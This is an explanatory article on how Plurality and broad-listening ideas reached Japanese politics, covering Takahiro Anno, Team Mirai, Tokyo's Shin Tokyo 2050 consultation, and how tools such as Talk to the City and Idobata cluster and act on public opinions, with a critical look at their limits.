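# Plurality and RadicalxChange ideas in Japanese politics: Takahiro Anno, Team Mirai and broad listening

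## How Plurality ideas reached Japan

Plurality (also written ⿻) is a programme for building technology that helps people cooperate across their social differences without erasing them. Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and former government minister, and the economist Glen Weyl proposed it in 2022. In 2024 they published a book of the same name, written with an international group of volunteers. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, put one of the book's concepts, broad listening, into his manifesto when he ran for governor of Tokyo that year. In 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which has since won seats in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

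Weyl works at Microsoft and co-wrote *Radical Markets* (2018), which proposes redesigning property and voting along economic lines. One of its proposals is quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel about an issue. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits, so two votes use four credits and three use nine. Weyl later started the RadicalxChange foundation (RxC) to promote new voting, funding and data institutions of this kind. Tang came to politics from software. According to the biographical notes in *Understanding Plurality*, an interview on the website of the Japanese software company Cybozu, Tang began programming at eight, dropped out of junior high school and founded a Silicon Valley startup at nineteen. Tang joined Taiwan's cabinet in 2016 and became the first head of its digital ministry in 2022.

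### The claim and its rivals

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang present their programme as a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised AI governance. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes both alternatives in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). Under technocracy, AI and a small human elite would run the economy, produce abundance and give everyone a decent share, perhaps as a basic income, but ordinary people's views on policy would hardly matter. Libertarians would instead secure property and contracts, leave the big projects to founders, and protect individuals mainly through their right to leave any system that treats them badly.

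Weyl expects libertarianism to end in conflict, because nobody coordinates, and technocracy to end in authoritarian rule. He thinks existing democracy will lose ground to both if it stagnates, so he and Tang want to rebuild democratic institutions with digital tools rather than merely defend the current ones. Buterin contributed to the book and is not a neutral reviewer, but his examples show a weakness in the scheme. They put the Chinese Communist Party and Sam Altman's advocacy of a basic income in the same category, so the two rival categories are more useful for identifying dangers than for describing anyone's politics.

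Weyl and Tang base their political argument on a sociological one from Georg Simmel. A city dweller works with one circle of people, worships with another and follows a football team with a third. The particular combination makes her an individual. If Simmel was right, libertarians are wrong to start from isolated individuals, and technocrats are wrong to imagine one planner who can stand above all the circles at once. Buterin illustrates how this affects the design of institutions with quadratic funding, a scheme he invented with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig for topping up private donations to public projects. It is provably ideal when donors act independently, but if even two of them collude, they can extract unlimited money from it, so the designer of such a scheme has to know how the participants are connected.

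Tang's contribution is mostly practical. When Uber arrived in Taiwan, thousands of citizens debated it on a discussion platform called vTaiwan, and the government adopted proposals that had won support on both sides, as Hirokazu Nishio of Cybozu recounts in *What is Plurality?* (2024). Tang also describes a habit among Taiwan's civic hackers that Buterin calls "fork and merge". Volunteers build a shadow copy of a government website, reachable by changing an "o" in the address to a zero. When the copy proves popular, the ministry merges its code into the official site, so the reformers stay inside the system they are trying to improve. Anno later ran for office with his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's work.

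### Broadcasting and broad listening

Broad listening means using software, now usually language models, to gather and organise the views of many people so that someone can understand them. It is the reverse of broadcasting, hence the name. A ten-minute television speech takes a mayor ten minutes whether a hundred residents watch or ten thousand. But if ten thousand residents each wrote back a paragraph that took a minute to read, reading them all would take her about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, and she would not remember everything she had read.

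The book's chapter *Augmented Deliberation* starts from that asymmetry. Technology has made it much easier for many people to hear one statement, but taking in a range of perspectives is still slow and laborious. The chapter credits the concept to Andrew Trask and says there is no known written source for it. It also quotes the economist Herbert Simon's line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention."

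Societies have usually coped by letting a few people speak for the rest. Elections give representatives legitimacy but are rigid and costly. Drawing names by lot is cheap and fair, though the people drawn may know little about the subject. Experts appointed by officials know more but have less legitimacy. Weyl, Tang and their co-authors think software can loosen the constraint itself. Their main working example is Polis, the tool behind vTaiwan, in which participants vote on one another's short statements and the software identifies opinion groups and the statements that win agreement across them. They argue that language models should allow more, since people could write at length and the model would summarize what they wrote. Their early example was Talk to the City, an open-source program that Anno's team later used.

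The chapter warns that people may reasonably refuse to be bound by a process they cannot follow, and it is much harder to explain how a model turned ten thousand paragraphs into a page than how a count of votes produces a winner. Models may also suppress some perspectives, and the more capable models are hard for humans to audit. The chapter therefore argues that voting and ordinary administrative rules should remain as checks "for a long time to come". In Japan, Nishio distinguishes more sharply between deciding something by vote and collecting opinions in order to understand the world. He places Polis in the second category, comparing it to a pair of glasses for whoever has to decide.

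### From a six-page statement to a Japanese book

Weyl and Tang first set out the concept of Plurality in September 2022, in a short document on RadicalxChange's site. The official Japanese translation is about six pages long. Nishio found no settled Japanese equivalent for the name and kept the English word in katakana, the script Japanese uses for foreign terms, partly because the contrasting term "singularity" was already written that way. When people asked him for a brief explanation of the idea, he replied that a concept that can be explained briefly in existing language is not new.

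Shunsuke Takagi, a researcher at the media institute of the news-app company SmartNews, founded Plurality Tokyo, and Nishio wrote about his part in its April 2023 gathering. The same month, Microsoft Research listed an article, *Plurality, Tokyo & Taipei* (2023), with a note crediting the concept to Tang, Weyl and the RadicalxChange community.

Weyl and Tang wrote *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024) openly on GitHub and gave up copyright in it, so Japanese readers could work on the text long before any publisher had a finished copy. These readers gathered on a public wiki, which had 44 participants by July 2024, according to Nishio's talk *Designing for Plurality* (2024). The group was closer to a reading group than a movement, but it had a direct link to the book, since Nishio is credited as an editor of the English edition, which RadicalxChange published on 20 May 2024.

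Cybozu's imprint, Cybozu-shiki Books, published the Japanese edition. To introduce it, the company held a conversation between Weyl, Tang and Hal Seki, the founder of the civic-technology group Code for Japan, with Nishio as moderator. The discussion included some doubt about whether the ideas would transfer from Taiwan, on the grounds that many Japanese are so used to democracy that they feel little urgency about it and, even when dissatisfied, seldom try to break down the barrier between government and citizens.

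Nishio had expected the translation by the end of 2024. It came out in 2025, with a phrase about turning conflict into creation added to the subtitle, and its supporters celebrated on 10 May with an afternoon of talks at Keio University in Tokyo. The wiki page *Plurality Tokyo Namerakaigi #2* has a summary of the day generated by Google's NotebookLM software, so its details deserve some caution. According to the summary, the political theorist Shigeki Uno was surprised and delighted to find Tocqueville, Dewey and Arendt in a book on technology, and argued that democracy means allowing many experiments rather than finding one popular will. Keigo Komamura, a constitutional lawyer, saw deliberation and experiment as a defence against populism. The economist Yosuke Yasuda, who had known Weyl at Princeton and translated *Radical Markets*, was mainly interested in alternative voting rules.

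This was a launch party, and the speakers were friendly. One of the more awkward questions was whether quadratic voting suits a culture in which people avoid stating strong opinions. Others, raised over drinks afterwards, were who would lead the Japanese community and how it would raise money.

### Kawakita's slips of paper and Suzuki's smooth society

Besides helping to translate, Nishio argued that Japan already had a tradition of broad listening in the KJ method, named after the initials of its inventor, Jiro Kawakita. Someone using it writes each observation on a separate slip of paper, groups the few slips that seem to belong together, names each small group, and only then combines the small groups into larger ones. The order is essential. In a passage from 1967 that Nishio quotes, Kawakita describes a person who decides in advance that the material falls under market research, quality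 control and labour management, and then sorts the slips into those three piles. Such a person has learned nothing, because he started with the categories.

Slips that fit no group matter too. Kawakita likened them to a monkey that keeps away from the troop, and he advised leaving them alone until a larger grouping takes them in naturally. A ministry that sorts public comments by department will miss complaints that cut across departments, and unusual comments will be filed under "other" and overlooked. Nishio thinks that much of this was lost when people abroad adopted the method as affinity mapping.

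He also argues that Japan in particular needs broad listening. Drawing on Erin Meyer's research on business cultures, he describes Japanese organisations as both hierarchical and dependent on consensus. Their members dislike confrontation, and most, he says, do not want to express opinions under their real names. A leader who waits for objections in a meeting will hear none and may conclude that everyone agrees, so she has to seek out anonymous opinions. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a broad generalisation about national character, and Nishio's slides give no figures to support it.

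Nishio took the idea of the smooth society (*nameraka* in Japanese) from Ken Suzuki, the chairman of SmartNews. Suzuki proposes keeping people's differences but blurring the borders between groups. This differs from a flat world, where everybody is alike, and a stepped world, where differences have hardened into camps. For example, a woman who lives in one town and works in another belongs partly to both. A smooth society would find some way to recognise that, while a stepped one would record her under a single address. The idea closely resembles Simmel's overlapping circles. Nishio connects it to software by arguing that people draw hard borders because their minds cannot hold much complexity, and that tools that extend what a mind can take in should let the borders soften.

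The organisers of the Keio event accordingly called it a *nameraka* meeting (*kaigi*). Suzuki gave one of the opening addresses. In his endorsement of the book, he calls Plurality a third way beyond libertarianism and technocracy, and says its ideals will be realised only if readers become activists.

### Anno and the elections

One activist, Takahiro Anno, had announced his party, Team Mirai, two days before the Keio event. Anno was born in Tokyo in 1990 and studied AI at the University of Tokyo. He worked for the Boston Consulting Group, ran a company that built automated dialogue systems and co-founded another that sells software for legal work. His first novel, *Circuit Switcher*, about self-driving cars, came out in 2022.

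Anno entered politics in June 2024 as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, one of dozens on the ballot. On 7 July he finished fifth with 154,638 votes, about 2.3 per cent, according to the Tokyo election commission (2024). The winner, Yuriko Koike, received 2,918,015 (Shinagawa Ward 2024). Weyl and Tang's co-authors have since added the campaign to the web edition of their chapter, and note that no candidate in their thirties had ever won so many votes in a Tokyo governor's race.

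Anno launched Team Mirai on 8 May 2025 and ran fifteen candidates in that July's election for the House of Councillors, the upper house. The party won about 1.5 million votes, or 2.6 per cent, and one seat, which went to Anno. Its vote share also exceeded the 2 per cent threshold for legal recognition as a political party.

Team Mirai gained much more in the election of 8 February 2026 for the House of Representatives, the more powerful lower house. It received 3,813,750 votes in the proportional ballot, 6.66 per cent of the total, and won eleven of the chamber's 465 seats, according to the official return from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026). All eleven seats came from this ballot, in which people vote for a party across a large region. The party had put up only fourteen candidates. Six of them also stood in single-member districts and lost there, with 156,853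 votes between them. Anno was still leading the party when Jo Jang-woo (2026) interviewed him for HuffPost Korea in August.

That dependence on proportional seats may soon matter. On 1 December 2026 the lower house passed a bill to abolish 31 of its 176 proportional seats, although all four expert witnesses had opposed the cut in committee (News On Japan, *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Parliamentary Seats*). The bill then went to the House of Councillors, where Anno sits.

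## Collecting and mapping opinions

Anno's campaign for governor and a later consultation by the Tokyo government both used Talk to the City to sort opinions. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that the computer scientist Peter Eckersley founded in 2021, developed the software. It is meant for leaders of large groups, such as unions and government agencies, who want to learn what their members think without setting questions that are too narrow. On 31 May 2024, Nishio tried it on public comments about AI and copyright. Anno announced his candidacy six days later, and on 12 June he published a first report on how people had reacted.

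### From comments to a map

The program takes a spreadsheet with two columns, one for each comment's number and one for its text. A single Python script runs the remaining steps, as Nishio explains in *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*. The text can come from X, a survey form or the comments under a news article. As an experiment, Nishio once fed in the *Plurality* book, paragraph by paragraph.

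First, a language model rewrites each comment as one or more short opinions. Suppose a resident writes, "My mother waited an hour for an ambulance, and toddlers have nowhere to play round here." The model should return two opinions, one about ambulances and one about playgrounds. The script gives the model a few worked examples to imitate. The version Nishio described in a *Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo by default. The copyright comments came from 2,013 people and yielded 5,957 opinions, nearly three per person.

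The software then converts every opinion into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar opinions get similar lists. In *pTTTC2024-11-12* (2024), Nishio's notes on a project about that year's general election, each list has 3,072 numbers. One can think of a list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. To compare two opinions *a* and *b*, the program calculates the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

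similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The distance between the two opinions is 1 minus the score.

A package called BERTopic groups the opinions. One of its components, HDBSCAN, finds places where many opinions lie close together and treats each as a cluster. Another, UMAP, reduces the thousands of dimensions to two in a way meant to keep neighbours together, so that every opinion can be shown as a dot on a screen. This distorts some distances, as flattening a globe does, so the gap between two distant clusters means very little. The axes of the map do not stand for left and right or for anything else.

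The program then names the clusters using TF-IDF, a formula that picks out words common in one cluster and rare in the others. The textbook version multiplies a word's frequency in the cluster by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of clusters and *n* is the number that contain the word. On a map with twenty clusters, "Tokyo" probably occurs in all twenty, so its score is zero because log(20/20) is zero. "Ambulance" may occur in only one cluster and will score high there. Finally, a language model writes a short commentary on each cluster, and the script puts everything on a web page.

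Nishio likes that a machine draws the groups, because this avoids the ready-made categories that Kawakita warned against. But the person running the tool can reintroduce them. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes another edition of Talk to the City, which uses the larger model GPT-4 and arranges opinions under topics and subtopics, with quotations. Users of this edition can set the number of clusters and suggest the main themes, so a ministry that suggests its own departments as themes will get opinions sorted by department.

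In January 2025 Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030, a politically neutral project to build open-source participation tools for any party or government. Two months later the project released a Japanese successor to Talk to the City called Kouchou AI, after Japanese governments' term for hearing from residents. *public information AI* (Nishio, 2025) lists the differences between the two. Kouchou AI reuses part of Talk to the City, but readers can open a large cluster to see the smaller ones inside it, and the software can pick out the clusters whose opinions lie closest together. Staff can upload a spreadsheet and adjust the settings on an ordinary web page, so a town hall no longer needs a programmer to make a report. At its release, the developers were still planning a defence against people who flood a consultation with submissions.

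### Listening during the campaign

For one of the 2024 maps, Anno's team collected public quote posts on X (reposts with an added comment) that responded to Anno. It removed the offensive ones with the Perspective API, a Google tool for flagging abusive comments. That left 1,191 posts to map, according to Nishio's talk *Designing for Plurality*.

Nishio does not give the number removed. It would be useful because a candidate's angriest critics are also likely to be the rudest, so a filter for insults may remove some of their objections too. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* also mentions the risk that moderation can silence particular groups or opinions. Anno said the first report gave him a more concrete picture of people's interests and concerns about him. A map of replies can do this for a candidate, but it includes only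 people who had already noticed him.

The team also collected and mapped posts with the hashtag #TOKYOAI. People could also phone a number and put questions to a copy of Anno's voice, as Tang has described. The most conspicuous channel was an AI avatar of Anno on YouTube. According to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, the avatar drew on his manifesto and answered 8,600 questions during a continuous 17-day livestream, or about one every three minutes.

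Nishio saw several advantages in the avatar. Japanese viewers already knew the format from VTubers, entertainers who appear online as animated characters, and newcomers could watch other people's exchanges before trying one. A candidate outside a station can talk to only a few people a day, and nobody records what they tell him. YouTube preserves the comments, so the team could analyze them with Talk to the City. This analysis matters more than the avatar's 8,600 answers, because explaining a manifesto is mostly broadcasting, and the avatar helps a campaign listen only if someone studies the questions.

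In September 2024 Anno asked Nishio what was still wrong with Talk to the City. Nishio replied that people had looked at a chart full of dots and then had nowhere to gather and discuss it. They could post a reaction under #TOKYOAI and hope that someone saw it. Nishio recorded the exchange in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*. The AI Objectives Institute accepts this as a deliberate limit of the tool, which collects and analyses opinions but does not bring participants into conversation.

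### Tokyo asks about the 2050s

Governor Koike, who had beaten Anno in July, was talking to him by about September. On 13 November 2024 he became an adviser on broad listening to GovTech Tokyo, an affiliate of the metropolitan government that handles its digital work. Koike's press-conference slides of 22 November announced the appointment and its first project, a call for opinions on what people wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. The answers would feed into a long-term strategy provisionally named Shin Tokyo 2050. People could reply with a hashtag on X, through a Google form, by email or by post.

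The city extended the deadline by a week, to 20 December. Nishio records in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening* that an interim report covered 11,622 opinions, from which the software had extracted 12,102 separate points. The final analysis came out with the draft strategy on 31 January 2025 and covered 27,915 opinions.

In its published analysis (2025), the Tokyo Metropolitan Government explains that it used the results to discover what concerned people, to help form its vision for the 2050s, and to reorganise its policy fields in plainer terms. The reorganisation is the easiest of these to check:

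| Old policy field | Fields in the draft strategy |
|---|---|
| Children | Children; child-rearing |
| Growth and learning | Education; young people (new) |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster preparedness; public safety; medical care |

Nishio, for example, was surprised to find that the earlier strategies had no field for tourism. Many comments near the culture cluster were about visitors. Some people wanted Tokyo to attract more tourists, while others complained of crowding and wanted foreigners to pay higher prices. In slides for a national government panel, Anno says the exercise also revealed that officials had overlooked support for young people, and that it brought the city's categories closer to the way residents think. Officials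 had grouped earthquakes and burglary under "safety", but the public thought of them separately.

These changes are to a table of contents, which has some influence on what a government pays attention to. The analysis lists each group of opinions beside related measures in the draft, but it does not show which measures, if any, the city added or altered because of them. The city also left out comments on taxation, the electoral system and other matters it cannot decide.

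Anno's slides claim that the process increased comments a hundredfold and did in a day work that used to take weeks by hand. When the city invited formal comments on the finished draft, it received 261 submissions, which it divided into 582 points, according to its summary of the responses (2025). The earlier call had drawn about 107 times as many opinions, but it had asked a question that anyone could answer in a sentence on X, while the formal consultation asked people to comment on a long official document. The channel and the question probably account for much of the increase. The formal process also gave participants a written reply to each point, which the map did not, though the reply was often that the city would bear the opinion in mind.

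The OECD reports a smaller time saving in Cambridge, England, where the council's consultation team estimated that a similar tool had cut the time needed to analyse written responses by about half. Anno's figure may cover only the sorting, and not the time people still need to read the results.

### Team Mirai's interviewer

Tokyo's interim figures also show that the 11,622 opinions produced barely more than one point each. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he wanted to draw deeper answers from people as well as reach many of them, and Team Mirai's AI interviewer is his attempt to do this. The party chooses a topic, configures a chatbot to ask about it and posts a link on social media. The chatbot questions anyone who follows the link and asks follow-up questions based on their answers.

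By 7 December 2025, the application's own dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totalling about 5,000 hours, or some 37 minutes per interview. Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short, so a minority of long ones must account for much of the total. The total may also include time when some people were away from the screen.

Nearly a third of the time was spent on a bill to reduce the number of seats in the Diet. In one forty-minute session on 18 October, the interviewer asked whether the respondent agreed with the reduction. It then asked why a smaller parliament would better reflect the popular will, and whether it would matter if the cut fell on proportional seats. The respondent gave about two dozen answers and eventually lost patience with the details, arguing that the Diet had to prove it could reform itself and that cutting its own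 size would do this in a way everyone could understand.

A tick-box survey would have recorded this person as a supporter of the bill. The interview shows that the support had little to do with representation, and a politician might address the same concern with a different reform. It also shows how questions can lead respondents. A question about proportional seats may raise something the respondent had never considered, and Team Mirai, a small party that relies on such seats, was not neutral on the issue.

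The consultation produced more than 36,000 messages, including the chatbot's. An AI-generated summary reduced them to thirteen findings, with dozens of citations to individual interviews. The party publishes each session with participants kept anonymous, so readers can check whether a finding matches what people wrote.

### Where the results can mislead

The AI Objectives Institute's process card assumes that whoever makes a report can survey a sufficiently representative sample of the population. Anno's campaign and the Tokyo government instead took opinions from anyone who chose to send them, and the city's analysis counts everyone who wrote in as "residents", wherever they lived.

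In the summer of 2024 Tokyo picked 4,000 adults at random from the residents' register for a postal survey about its public communications, and 1,544 replied, according to its summary of the survey (2024). If the people who did not reply resembled those who did, a percentage from 1,544 answers should be accurate to about 2.5 points either way. No such margin can be calculated for the 27,915 opinions, although there are eighteen times as many, because they did not come from a random sample. Only 17.6 per cent of the people in their twenties replied to the survey, against 42.1 per cent of those in their fifties. An online call may well reach some people whom the survey missed, but the city cannot learn from it what share of Tokyo agrees with them.

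One person can account for many dots on the map. A long comment may produce three dots, and submitting it fifty times may produce 150. Copies have almost identical embeddings, so they form dense clusters. Kouchou AI's feature for finding the densest clusters could therefore highlight an organised campaign unless the planned defence against mass submissions works. Anno has suggested verifying participants with Japan's national identity card. That would stop one person from posing as fifty, but it might also deter people who prefer to stay anonymous.

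Even an accurate cluster is easy to misread. If 400 commenters ask for more parks and 40 ask for better dementia care, this doesn't mean people want parks ten times as much, because nobody asked the 400 about dementia care or the 40 about parks. Polis avoids this error by having people vote on statements. Talk to the City only records what came to people's minds, and it can place opposite views on a subject close together because people express them in the same words.

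Whether unusual opinions stay visible depends largely on the summaries, and Tokyo's are uneven. One includes both the many people who hope to see more *kodomo shokudo*, cafeterias that give children free or cheap meals, and others who would prefer a society that did not need them. According to the summary on crime, everyone who commented wants a society where people can live in safety, which probably nobody would oppose. A model that looks for what a few hundred similar comments have in common will tend to produce sentences like this and leave out a specific idea that only one person raised, such as one about street lighting.

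The AI Objectives Institute tested the accuracy of its own tool on interviews with former prisoners in Michigan. Of the 529 claims the model extracted, reviewers removed 26 (4.91 per cent) or flagged them as inaccurate or in the wrong category. After corrections, they had to remove 2.84 per cent. In other reports, up to a tenth of the opinions were redundant or misfiled. Language models have improved much since 2024 and should now make fewer such mistakes. But the test checked only the claims the model extracted, so the error rate leaves out anything it missed. The test is also weak evidence of how well the tool handles short, ironic posts in Japanese. In a 2021 experiment in Madrid described by the OECD, similar techniques reduced information overload, but the summaries of comments still needed work.

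Finally, the clusters depend on the settings, although Nishio has written on his page *Talk to the City* that the method's results are robust to the choice of parameters. In his notes from November 2024, he wanted between 30 and 100 clusters, but HDBSCAN does not let the user choose a number. Instead, the user sets the minimum cluster size, and lowering it produces more clusters. A tourism cluster might appear at one value and merge into culture at another, so Tokyo's new policy field could partly reflect a programmer's choice. Anno says that the project published its prompts. Outsiders who also have the comments and the other settings can rerun the analysis and see which clusters still appear.

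Anno acknowledged to Schneier and Sanders that the tools can be systematically biased, because the people who use them may select themselves and the AI may give an incomplete or slanted version of what they say. He therefore uses the results to learn about a wider range of views than he would otherwise meet, not as a count of votes. This addresses the problem of cluster size well, provided that journalists and officials read the maps in the same way. It does less for people who never open the link, because their views are missing from the range as well as from the count, and the map does not show Anno that they are missing.

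## Turning suggestions into policy

An opinion map can show a politician what people want, but people still have to write the policy and decide whether to adopt it. Anno first opened this work to the public in 2024, when he put his manifesto on GitHub and invited people to edit it.

### How a stranger changed the manifesto

GitHub keeps every version of a text and records who changed what. A reader who wants a different policy copies the manifesto, edits the passage and submits the edit with a reason, which programmers call a pull request. The site shows the old wording beside the new, and other people can comment. The owner of the text merges the change into the official version or closes the request. Rejected requests normally stay where others can read them.

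In July 2024 a user named sumersummer800 proposed that Anno's health policy include public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that can make babies seriously ill. A vaccinated mother passes antibodies to her child before birth. A day later the user could see the change in the platform. Anno chose this example when Schneier and Sanders asked him for a meaningful policy he had adopted through the system.

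Public funding for the vaccine has since become national policy, but Schneier and Sanders offer no evidence that the suggestion contributed to it. Anno lost the election that month and held no office. The user had changed a candidate's promise, which few voters ever do, but this is a smaller achievement than changing national policy.

According to *colab conf*, a set of notes on one of Anno's talks, the team received over 100 pull requests in 15 days and merged about 85. Schneier and Sanders put the number merged at 87 and add that some were technical updates with little bearing on policy. Anyone who made a proposal therefore had a good chance of having it accepted, but GitHub is designed for programmers, and only a technical minority took part.

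### Easier to propose, harder to get accepted

Anno's team built Idobata so that people who don't know what a pull request is could also propose changes. The name refers to neighbours chatting around a well. A citizen tells a chatbot what she would like to change, and the bot drafts the edit and files the pull request for her.

Participation was much higher for version 1.0 of Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto, which attracted about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through the bot. The party accepted 348, of which 190 came through the bot. The rates below are calculated from these figures and the 2024 counts.

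| Round and route | Suggestions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GitHub | Over 100 | 87 | Roughly 80% |
| 2025, all routes | About 9,700 | 348 | 3.6% |
| 2025, Idobata | About 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| 2025, direct | About 190 | 158 | Roughly 80% |

The last rate is imprecise because it depends on a rounded percentage. If the bot's true share was 97.5 per cent, people made about 240 direct proposals and the party accepted 65 per cent of them. If the share was a little above 98 per cent, the party accepted nearly all of them. Either way, the acceptance rate for direct proposals was at least thirty times the rate for the bot's.

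Few of the bot's suggestions were adopted, probably in part because some were poor, since a person can send one after a minute's chat. But many may have been duplicates. If 200 people ask for cheaper childcare and the party adopts one amendment, 199 of their suggestions count as failures even though all 200 people got what they wanted. The direct proposals came from people who knew the document and the software, and if 2025 was like 2024, some were minor technical fixes that were easy to accept.

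The bot also accounted for more than half of the accepted changes, and the 190 it contributed were over twice the total for 2024. Easier participation therefore brought in usable ideas that GitHub alone would probably have missed, but it also shifted work from contributors to reviewers. At five minutes each, 9,700 suggestions would take one reviewer about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks. A party that cannot spare the time has to skim the suggestions or let software decide which ones a human sees, and using software this way raises the same summarising problems as the opinion maps.

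For the lower house election of February 2026, Team Mirai used an app that it advertised as a manifesto that speaks for itself. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), an article on Schneier's website, reports that the app drew more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 policy suggestions. It does not give the number of suggestions accepted, so the acceptance rate cannot be compared with those of 2025. Anno told Jo that the party revised its manifesto during an election campaign in response to citizens' proposals.

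### Who decides

Idobata drafts amendments, but Anno decides which ones to accept. Schneier and Sanders see this as a strength, because voters know whom to hold responsible for the manifesto. It also means that a suggestion changes the manifesto only if he finds it persuasive.

The sales tax was the biggest issue of the 2026 election. The major parties promised to cut it to help households with rising prices. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions from the public and kept its position that the rate should stay unchanged. It instead proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions.

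Anno told Jo that the tax is a main source of money for social security, so a cut would pass the cost to future generations. He also said that richer households would gain more from a cut because they spend more, and that once the rate was lowered, raising it again would be politically very hard. He would rather send payments automatically to people whose incomes are low enough to need them. He was still making the case in July 2026, when he asked the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to "change course decisively", as News On Japan reported in *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*.

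Refusing to follow the suggestions is consistent with Anno's view that his tools are not for counting votes. A few dozen comments from volunteers would be a poor reason to reverse a tax policy. But a leader could use the same principle to keep any opinion he already holds and say that he listened. Better evidence of listening would be a case in which the public changed Anno's mind on something that mattered to him. The RSV proposal is not such a case, since he had no known objection to it.

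A dispute over asthma inhalers before the 2025 election is closer to such a test, although the outcome is less clear. Anno faced a backlash over what a journalist later described as a proposal to limit insurance cover to patients who were already using inhalers preventively. Version 1.0 of Team Mirai's health manifesto does not mention inhalers, but it does contain a general principle that could lead to such a proposal. Japanese patients pay a share of their medical costs that depends mainly on age and income. The standard share is 30 per cent, whether the treatment is for a cold or for cancer. The party would consider varying the share according to how well a treatment works, what it costs and how serious the illness is. It would judge effectiveness from national medical records and support software that calculates the charge at the counter.

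Asthma is an awkward case for such a rule because a patient who uses a preventive inhaler every day may have few symptoms as a result. A scheme that considered only her present condition could charge her more for the medicine that keeps her well. The manifesto partly addresses this by also proposing to reward treatment that improves patients' health, including the management of chronic disease. But it does not discuss the dispute, so it leaves unclear whether the party withdrew the inhaler proposal, reworded it, or never intended what its critics attacked.

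In an October 2026 declaration, Anno acknowledged that the party had published how people could submit opinions and what it finally decided, but that everything in between remained a "black box". He promised to release videos of the internal meetings where the party decides how to vote on bills. Information from private conversations with experts, other parties and people affected by a policy would stay confidential.

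He also mentioned a discouraging precedent, the Czech Pirate Party, which used to hold its internal debates on an open online forum. In October 2024 its members voted to let only members and registered supporters read them. The online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun described the declaration in *Team Mirai Publishes Its "OKR" Goals* (2026), an article about Team Mirai's targets for the last three months of the year.

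### From Mirai Gikai to the Diet

A manifesto matters less after an election, particularly for a small party. Anno told Jiji Press that he wanted 21 seats in the lower house and 11 in the upper, the minimum needed to submit bills without help from other lawmakers (*Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested*, 2026). The party has 11 seats in the lower house and one in the upper, so for now its members mostly have to influence policy by questioning ministers, negotiating and voting.

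The party released Mirai Gikai in October 2025 to connect the public to that work. Each bill before the Diet has a page that summarizes its likely effects, tracks its progress, links to news coverage and gives the party's position if it has one. Readers can ask a chatbot questions and submit opinions. The party reported 440,000 views in the first two days, which suggests considerable interest in parliamentary bills, although viewing a page takes little effort.

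Anno told Jo that opinions submitted by people affected by a bill had been the basis for questions in the Diet, and that the government's answers had in some cases moved policy. He did not name the cases. Under the party's targets, the office of Eitaro Suda, a lower house member, aims for a second success in land and transport policy, which implies that the party already counts a first. Another member, Yuya Mineshima, aims to create a case in which "voices moved the Diet".

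Team Mirai has defined when a lawmaker's office can claim to have influenced the government. The office needs a result such as a minister's commitment in the Diet, a supplementary resolution attached to a bill, a ministry's reply to a formal request, or a change in an official document. The government must not have already announced the measure. If the government says it will consider the matter, its reply must specify what it will consider, where and when. The office must also record which part of an AI interview corresponds to which part of the questioning.

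This is a stricter standard than politicians usually apply to their own achievements. The last condition would let outsiders trace a question back to a citizen, but it would not show whether the lawmaker had already planned the question and then looked for an interview to support it. As of 30 October 2026, the party had not yet made its first monthly assessment of these targets.

Its other results were mixed one month into the quarter. The party had collected and published 2,741 opinions towards a goal of 10,000. It had also gathered views on job losses from AI and on AI-related cyberattacks, turned them into recommendations and sent these to the government, which completed its part of the process. But it also planned to put every top-priority bill of the autumn session through a cycle of public listening and revision, and progress on this was at 0 per cent. This target may be the hardest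 to meet, because bills follow the Diet's timetable and a consultation is useless if it finishes after the vote.

One person can currently submit any number of opinions to Mirai Gikai. Anno said in August 2026 that the party planned to link the system to My Number, Japan's national identity number. Even with that link, an association with a thousand real members could ask each of them to submit the same paragraph.

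### The utility party

Anno calls Team Mirai a "utility party", meaning that it should supply infrastructure to the rest of Japanese politics as well as compete in it. The tools are open source, so any party can run its own copy. State funding helps pay for them. The party received roughly $1 million after Anno won his seat in 2025 and began hiring engineers, and the figure rose to about $5 million after the 2026 election. Anno told Jo that the greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use the systems and make better decisions, and that winning seats was only a means to that end.

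Some of Team Mirai's tools are more attractive to other parties than the rest. The Democratic Party for the People has launched its own version of Action Board, an app that awards supporters points for tasks such as putting up posters, handing out leaflets and sharing posts. By late November 2025, more than 19,000 people had recorded over 240,000 actions on Team Mirai's version. Users can also earn points for suggesting a policy, but the app is mainly a way to organise volunteers. It helps a party spread its message, which every party already wants to do, and commits it to very little listening.

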